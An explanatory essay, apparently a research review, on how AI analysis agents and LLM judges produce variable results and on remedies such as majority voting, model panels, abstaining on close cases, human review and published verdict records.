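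Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and then chose one to report. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap between their results grew as they decided what to try next, and again when they chose which result to report. In one example, two agents found almost the same slightly negative relationship between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent accepted it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them.

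The result depended heavily on the choice of immigration measure. Analyses that used the number of immigrants living in a country mostly found a negative effect, and those that used the number arriving were more likely to find a positive one. Pro-immigration agents used arrivals more often.

Beliefs may have mattered more here than in Bertran and colleagues' experiment because the search was longer. An agent that must choose among 100 analyses has many more chances to act on a belief than one that runs a single analysis. Holtdirk and colleagues, whose agents had one published claim to test, also found that supportive and sceptical instructions made little difference.

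### What reviewers can detect

An AI reviewer passed 137 of Miao and colleagues' 160 reports (86%), with similar pass rates for agents with opposing beliefs. The researchers also showed 40 of the analyses to people with doctoral-level training in statistics, three for each analysis. In 31 of the 40 (78%), at least two of the three found no major error.

Miao and colleagues conclude that both sides produced sound analyses. The evidence for this is weaker than the pass rates suggest, because the AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on only 70% of the 40 analyses. If the AI reviewer passed 86% of this sample too, about 70% agreement would be expected by chance. The human reviewers also often disagreed with one another. Such reports can pass review, but it is less clear how many of them should have passed.

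The reviewers saw only a summary of each final analysis, so they couldn't tell that an agent had picked it from 100 analyses. Bertran and colleagues' auditor could read everything the agent had done. It rejected over half of the runs in which the agent was told to search for support, compared with 21% to 23% of the others. Many of the accepted runs still disagreed, because two good methods can give different results and an auditor has no reason to reject either.

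The spread of results among Gao and Xiao's agents also stayed almost the same after they read AI reviews, although 42% of the agents changed a measure. By contrast, peer review had reduced the spread among the human finance teams.

After Gao and Xiao showed the agents the five top-rated reports, the spread within the measures the agents converged on fell by 80% to 99%. Much of this drop came from copying. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. Agreement among agents that have read the same reports is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

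### When a model supplies the data

Many researchers have a model label texts but do the statistics themselves. For example, the model might mark each sentence in party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing, and the researchers would then test whether the Conservatives used more right-wing sentences than Labour.

Even accurate labels can produce a false difference between groups. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 manifesto sentences from Labour and 1,000 from the Conservatives, and half of each party's sentences are right-wing. A model labels every sentence correctly except for 50 right-wing Labour sentences, which it marks as left-wing. Its accuracy is 97.5%, but by its labels the right-wing share is 50% for the Conservatives and 45% for Labour, a statistically significant difference.

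Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this kind of problem changes a conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and at least five prompts per task. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. They ran all the models at temperature zero, so the differences come mostly from the choice of model and prompt, not run-to-run noise.

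With the best models, about 31% of conclusions were wrong, compared with 53% for random labels. This rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the human labels. Missed differences were more common than false ones, and GPT-4o reversed the direction of about 4% of the real differences. Errors were most common near the threshold for significance, where a tiny change in the labels can change the conclusion, so some of the 31% reflects the threshold more than the labels. The models are old now, and newer ones may do better.

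Someone who wanted a particular answer could usually have found it by trying different models and prompts. In 94% of cases where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. Where the human labels did show a significant difference, some combination produced a significant result in the opposite direction 68% of the time. High rates are unsurprising with at least 90 combinations to try, but limiting the choice to the seven best models still allowed a false difference in 70% of cases.

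### A published finding as a stored verdict

All readers of a published finding share one judgment, which results from one series of choices by one team or agent. A hundred articles citing the same analysis add no evidence about whether another reasonable analysis would have reached the same conclusion.

Many journals now require researchers to share their code, so anyone can rerun the script and get the published number. This protects against invented results and copying errors, but it also repeats every choice written into the script. If an agent measured trading volume in dollars, rerunning its script will show a rise every time, even though 60 of Gao and Xiao's 150 agents counted shares instead and typically found a fall. To learn how typical an analysis is, someone has to rerun the agent and let it write a new script.

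Shared code still reveals choices that readers would otherwise miss. Balaji and colleagues found that 7% to 9% of the decisions in the soccer analyses were in the code but not in the written report. A critic with the script can change one of these decisions and see whether the result changes.

AI agents also make it cheap to repeat an analysis and choose which result to publish. Each of Miao and colleagues' runs took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. If one run in ten supported a claim, someone who paid about $34 for 20 independent runs would have an 88% chance of getting at least one that supported it. Readers could reproduce that result exactly from the published script, but they would not know about the other 19 runs.

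### Revealing uncertainty through cheap repetition

The low price also makes it practical to repeat an analysis many times and see how much the results vary. Menkveld and colleagues' study took about 27 years of human work, so researchers rarely measure how much a finding depends on who analysed the data. Gao and Xiao's experiment took about 25 hours and cost $1,558. A single human team normally publishes one analysis, and readers can't see how other teams' results would have differed. Bertran and colleagues argue that researchers should therefore treat AI analyses as a distribution and report the spread.

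Repeating an analysis can also show that a finding depends little on unstated choices. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one human team from the soccer study and let them make the choices it left open. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own.

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone might have run. It is twice the share of analyses with a result at least as high as the reported one, or twice the share with a result at least as low, whichever is smaller. If 1.5% of the analyses are at least as negative as a reported negative result, its m-value is 0.03. An m-value concerns how the result might vary with new analysis choices, rather than with new data as a p-value does.

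For the immigration question, 4,392 analyses passed AI review, and collecting them cost about $100. The middle 95% of their estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's confidence interval. Of the results that human researchers reported, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if those results were typical of the agents' analyses.

Miao and colleagues see signs of selective reporting in this excess, but it may instead arise because human researchers use different methods. About a fifth of the human analyses used methods that no agent used. An unusual result can also be correct if most analysts make the same mistake. The m-value depends on which agents are in the comparison, including how many hold each belief, although rebuilding the comparison with another company's model gave similar values.

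Agents may also show too little variation. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents estimated trends with the same basic type of regression, and none used an approach that 58% of the human teams chose, though the task's wording may have encouraged this. When Gao and Xiao gave the task to 35 agents running OpenAI models, 34 measured volume in shares. Their answers were much closer together, but a researcher who used only those agents would have seen little sign that volume in dollars had risen.

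Finally, a map of alternative analyses also depends on model judgments. For one of the ten published papers, Gao and Xiao's system chose a strict significance test, and none of the 180 alternatives supported the paper's conclusion. When another model chose the test, 38% did. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) covers 306 papers, but its agents analysed each paper only once and a single AI auditor rated the choices, so nobody knows how much its results would change on a rerun.

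## Remedies and what each one repairs

An organisation can reduce run-to-run noise by running the judge model several times and taking the majority verdict. If each run independently returns "pass" with probability p, "pass" wins a vote of three with probability p³ + 3p²(1−p). For p = 0.7, that is about 78%.

| Probability of "pass" on one run | Wins 3 votes | Wins 11 votes | Wins 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
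| 0.9 | 97% | 99.97% | practically 100% |
| 0.7 | 78% | 92% | practically 100% |
| 0.55 | 57% | 63% | 84% |

At p = 0.7, two people who each take the majority of eleven runs get different answers 14% of the time, down from 42% with single runs. At p = 0.55, the rate falls only from 50% to 46%, and it would take about 270 votes for "pass" to win 95% of the time. A practical number of votes therefore leaves the closest cases unsettled.

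*From Discovery to Decision* (2026) describes a rule that stops a vote once the remaining votes cannot change the winner. With eleven votes and two possible verdicts, voting stops when one verdict has six. At p = 0.9, this takes about 6.7 calls on average. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) proposes giving more calls to the cases whose scores vary most. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a method from the UK AI Security Institute that stops the runs when an estimate is precise enough. On a 200-item evaluation with ten planned runs per item, it removed 57% to 97% of the runs without changing the overall conclusions.

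### How many runs are enough?

Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times each, at temperature 1. On average, a single run matched that judge's most common verdict 86% of the time. The two judges' most common verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 questions, or 76%. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is based on single runs and the second on most common verdicts. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so part of the variation within a judge comes from position bias.

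Yagubyan then drew smaller samples from the 50 verdicts to see how often their majority matched that of the full set. Three runs matched about 90% of the time on average, and eleven matched 95% of the time. But on the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. The paper's abstract implies that 15 runs are enough for 95% on such questions, which its table contradicts.

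Ayyagari proposes at least five reruns and Yagubyan at least ten, but close cases need more runs than clear ones, so no fixed number suits both. To use fewer runs overall, Yagubyan also suggests running every case five to ten times and those that look close 20 to 50 times.

A majority vote recovers the judge's usual answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If an applicant deserves to pass but the judge returns "pass" only 30% of the time, a majority vote of three runs reduces the applicant's chance of passing to 22%, and a vote of eleven reduces it to 8%. Yagubyan calls verdicts that differ from the majority "incorrect", although the experiment had no correct answers to compare them with.

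### What more runs buy in accuracy

Averaging repeated scores can improve accuracy when the judge is usually right. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 by having it score four answers to each of 1,753 questions, and counted it correct when the best answer got the highest score. Averaging eight scores per answer raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5% at five times the cost. Averaging three gave most of that gain.

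However, a tie for the highest score counted as a mistake, and averaging reduced ties from 20.4% to 4.5% of questions. If every tie had been between the best answer and one other, and a coin toss had settled it, the gain from averaging would have been only about 2 points.

One extra sentence about what matters for each type of question, such as valid reasoning in mathematics, added 3 points at almost no cost. With that sentence and eight runs, a smaller model matched the 81.5% at roughly a quarter of the cost. Clearer criteria can reduce errors that the runs share, which rerunning cannot do.

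In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) measured the error that remains after models score the same work repeatedly. Two fairly small models scored their own solutions to mathematics, programming and puzzle problems. More scoring kept reducing the run-to-run noise in their rankings, while the error shared across runs levelled off. Extrapolating the trend, Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that 91% to 99% of the remaining error would be shared. A model may be unusually bad at spotting its own mistakes, so the share could be lower when a model judges other people's work.

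Voting also changes which accuracy figure applies, so an office that tests single runs and then uses majority votes has tested a different system. The job-search company Indeed points out that a judge with 70% accuracy on single runs has about 78% accuracy with three votes, if its errors don't depend on the case. But real errors do depend on the case. When Yang and colleagues formed juries from repeated votes of one Qwen3 model, the votes' errors had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, so even an unlimited number of votes was equivalent to barely more than one independent judge.

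### Panels of different models

A majority vote among different models can correct a mistake that only one of them makes, but the models share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 comparisons from RewardBench, a test for judges. The three models were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. By the formula for correlated judges, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

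Hossain and colleagues found that panels mixing strong and weak models contained more independent evidence. A panel of six leading models and five small ones provided as much evidence as 3.8 independent judges. It was the most accurate panel on a set of safety comparisons. On RewardBench, however, it was right only 91.5% of the time, less often than the three strong models, so more independent votes don't help much if many of them are poor.

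An organisation should compare a panel of models with its best member before paying for the panel. On Kohli's three tests, the best single model matched or beat the panel of nine. On one test, the panel's unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, but they would have been right 99.99% of the time if the models' errors had been independent. A panel is easier to justify when the judges' scores are averaged, because Messing found that adding judges makes the result depend less on how strict any one judge is.

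### More judges or more sampled answers

An evaluator can reduce the effect of any one judge's strictness by having several judges score the same chatbot answer. Having the chatbot write several answers, and scoring each one once, reduces the effect of chance on what it writes. Zhu and colleagues propose rotating through the judges, so that each new answer goes to the next judge on the list.

The table applies their formulas and estimates to the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, with 80 questions, five judges and five judge calls per question. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the errors exclude variation from the choice of questions.

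| Use of the five calls | Standard error of the average score |
|---|---|
| One judge scores five answers | 0.98 |
| Five judges score the same answer | 0.084 |
| A random judge scores each of five answers | 0.082 |
| Five judges take turns, one answer each | 0.066 |

Rotating the five judges needs no more calls than using one judge throughout, but it only balances differences in strictness among them. An error that all five make remains. Rotation also suits averages better than individual decisions. If a grant office rotated its judges across applications, one applicant would get a lenient judge and another a strict one.

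### Sampling across wordings

"Opinion fuzzing" means putting a question to several models in many wordings, and sometimes asking them to answer as a domain expert or a sceptic. This is done both to average the verdicts and to learn what they depend on. If proposals get more favourable verdicts when the question is whether they are "achievable" than when it is whether they will succeed, the office has to decide which question it meant to ask.

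When Yagubyan tried a second wording with the same meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 combinations of judge and question. Rerunning a single wording would not have shown these changes.

If none of the models knows something, the approach cannot supply it, and their answers may cluster tightly around the same mistake. Simulated experts may not disagree in the way real ones do. The approach also doesn't determine what background research the models should see. It becomes expensive too, since five models and 20 wordings already make 100 calls before any reruns.

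*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) looked at cases where a model was consistent but wrong. In 77.7% of them, the model gave the same wrong answer to all three altered versions of the request, so no vote across those versions could have corrected the error. The figure is high partly because the study selected these cases for consistency.

### Reporting a probability or "too close to call"

Reporting only the majority verdict hides the vote split, which is the most direct evidence of how close the case was for the judge. Publishing "7 of 10 runs returned pass" is more informative, although the 95% interval for the probability that a run returns pass is still wide, from about 35% to 93%.

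When a judge's verdict probabilities are available, a user can average over them instead of taking the most likely verdict. Averaging was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons by Wang and colleagues. If the judge writes its reasoning before its verdict, rerunning it in full gives a safer probability to publish than using the probability of the final word.

An organisation can also decline to give a verdict on close cases, for example by announcing one only if at least nine of eleven runs agree.

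| Probability of "pass" on one run | Announces "pass" | Announces "fail" | Too close to call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98.5% | practically never | 1.5% |
| 0.7 | 31% | 0.06% | 69% |
| 0.55 | 6.5% | 1.5% | 92% |

Two people who each follow this rule get opposite verdicts at most 0.2% of the time, however close the case is. One may still get a verdict when the other gets "too close to call", but that is usually a milder conflict. The rule does not protect against a judge that is wrong on 95% of runs, because such a judge will almost always reach the required nine votes for the wrong verdict.

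### Sending cases to people

A website can tell readers that a claim is unsettled, but an applicant needs a decision. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) proposed starting with a cheap judge model and using a stronger one only when its confidence is low. If no model's confidence is high enough, the system gives no verdict and a person can decide.

The organisation has to choose how much confidence is enough. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) sets this threshold using cases that people have already labelled. For an error limit of 10%, the number of mistakes among the accepted cases must be at least one less than a tenth of the cases accepted. If the judge would decide 200 of the labelled cases, at most 19 of those verdicts may be wrong. The method then applies the same threshold to new cases.

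At that limit, four open models decided 25% to 54% of comparisons from MT-Bench and 59% to 98% of those from RewardBench. The researchers had removed comparisons that people rated as ties, so the models would probably decide fewer in ordinary use. The limit holds only on average, and only if new cases resemble the labelled ones. An overall error rate of 10% could mean 2% for one group of applicants and 30% for another.

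For factual questions, searching for evidence first may be better than sending the case straight to a person. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a judge model whose verdict is uncertain searches the web and judges again, then flags the case for human review if the verdict is still uncertain.

Asking the judge how confident it is can be a poor way to choose cases for expert labeling. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, gave a GPT-5.6 model descriptions of weighted dice and asked it to predict the rolls. The model's reported confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when it had no useful information, but 15 when it had nearly complete information and its predictions were almost perfect.

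*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that confidence was more useful for some judges than for others. GPT-6 changed its verdict 23 times when the order of two answers was reversed, always with a confidence below 0.9. But 70% of Qwen3.5's changes and 52% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's were at 0.9 or above. An organisation therefore has to test how useful confidence is for the judge it uses.

Lail also separates cases where the judge lacks knowledge from those where experts disagree. Human labels can supply the missing knowledge, but one more opinion will not settle a question on which experts are evenly split. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, a 2026 paper on content moderation, Bachar, Levi and colleagues send cases with unclear evidence to senior reviewers and use gaps in the rules to prompt policy changes, since a clearer rule could settle many future cases at once.

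The right number of reviews depends on how the cost of a review compares with the cost of an error. If a review costs $20 and a wrong rejection costs $500, a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error exceeds 4%. Bachar and colleagues estimated the cost of an error from the customers a company would lose, and set the cost of a review at about 64% of that. On those figures, a review is worthwhile only when the chance of an error exceeds about 64%. Counting the harm to the person whose post or application was misjudged could justify many more reviews.

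### Publishing one stored verdict

When many people need the same answer, an organisation can give them all one stored verdict and spend more effort on getting it right. If a thousand readers look up a claim, storing the majority verdict of eleven runs takes about 1% as many calls as running the judge once for each reader. If the judge rates a false claim "true" on 30% of runs, the stored majority has an 8% chance of misleading everyone, compared with 30% for a stored single run.

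Consistency alone gives readers no way to detect a mistake, so the verdict needs a public record.

| What the record contains | What people can do with it |
|---|---|
| The case, the evidence and the date | See whether new evidence has made the verdict out of date |
| The full setup, including instructions, order of answers, temperature and any seed | Look for a biased question and test other wordings |
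| The provider and the model snapshot | Repeat the runs while that version is available |
| The number of runs and the voting rule, both fixed in advance | Check that nobody stopped at a convenient result |
| The vote split, including unreadable replies | Tell a close case from a clear one |
| The error rate on similar cases with known answers | Judge how much shared error to expect |
| The route of appeal, with a deadline and a named reviewer | Get a mistake corrected for everyone |

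A person who can consider new evidence should review each appeal, rather than the model just being rerun. If the appeal succeeds, the publisher should replace the stored verdict and keep the old one visible. For private applications, the record should go to the applicant instead of the public. Publishing the instructions lets people test drafts on the judge before submitting, so a grant office might release them only after the deadline.

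### Repeating an answer exactly

Deterministic computation also gives people the same answer, as long as they send exactly the same request to the same setup. Besides vLLM and SGLang, DeepSeek now has a deterministic mode in production software, according to *Vosti* (2026). Such modes can still slow a shared server considerably. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed a repeatable reply slowed the whole batch by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the computation the same shape however many requests arrive, and processed 15% to 324% more text than batch-invariant software.

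Fixing a judge model's seed makes its verdict repeatable, but a repeatable verdict can be just as arbitrary as a random one. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes 100 classifiers trained on different samples of the same data. All 100 made the same prediction about one person but split evenly on another. In COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, about 20% of decisions resembled the even split. A court that adopted one of the classifiers would get the same prediction about the second person every time, but that prediction would depend on which classifier the court happened to adopt. Likewise, rerunning a judge model with the same seed doesn't show what verdicts other seeds would have produced.

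Repeatability is most useful with a published record, because outsiders can then check the reported votes, as they could check a prediction market's official run.

### Matching the remedy to the use

Majority voting makes a weak application less likely to pass through repeated tries. An applicant with a 20% chance of passing on a single run has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten tries, but only an 11% chance if each verdict is the majority of eleven runs. For an applicant with a 45% chance per run, however, ten tries under majority voting still give a 99% chance. So the office also needs to limit resubmissions, for example by keeping the earlier verdict unless the application has changed substantially.

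| Remedy | Separate calls | Stored verdict | Repeated tries | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of many runs | Fewer contradictions, except in close cases | Less risk of fixing an unlucky run for everyone | Protects against weak cases, much less against close ones | The judge's usual mistakes |
| Panel of different models | Less dependence on one model, at a higher cost per user | Affordable for a widely used answer | Harder to exploit one model's preferences | Mistakes the models share |
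| Several wordings | Helps if every request goes through the same set | Reveals whether the answer depends on phrasing | Small edits gain less | Mistakes that survive rewording |
| "Too close to call" | Opposite verdicts become rare | Warns readers about a close case | A narrow majority no longer wins | Confident mistakes |
| Human review | Too expensive for every request | Practical for important or disputed answers | A reviewer can look at earlier attempts | Reviewers' own errors and disagreements |
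| Deterministic computation | Same answer to identical requests | Lets others check the reported result | Stops unchanged retries only | Arbitrary choices in the setup |
| Published record with appeal | Replaces conflicting answers with one | Lets people find and correct mistakes | Works if the first verdict stands until an appeal succeeds | Mistakes nobody challenges |
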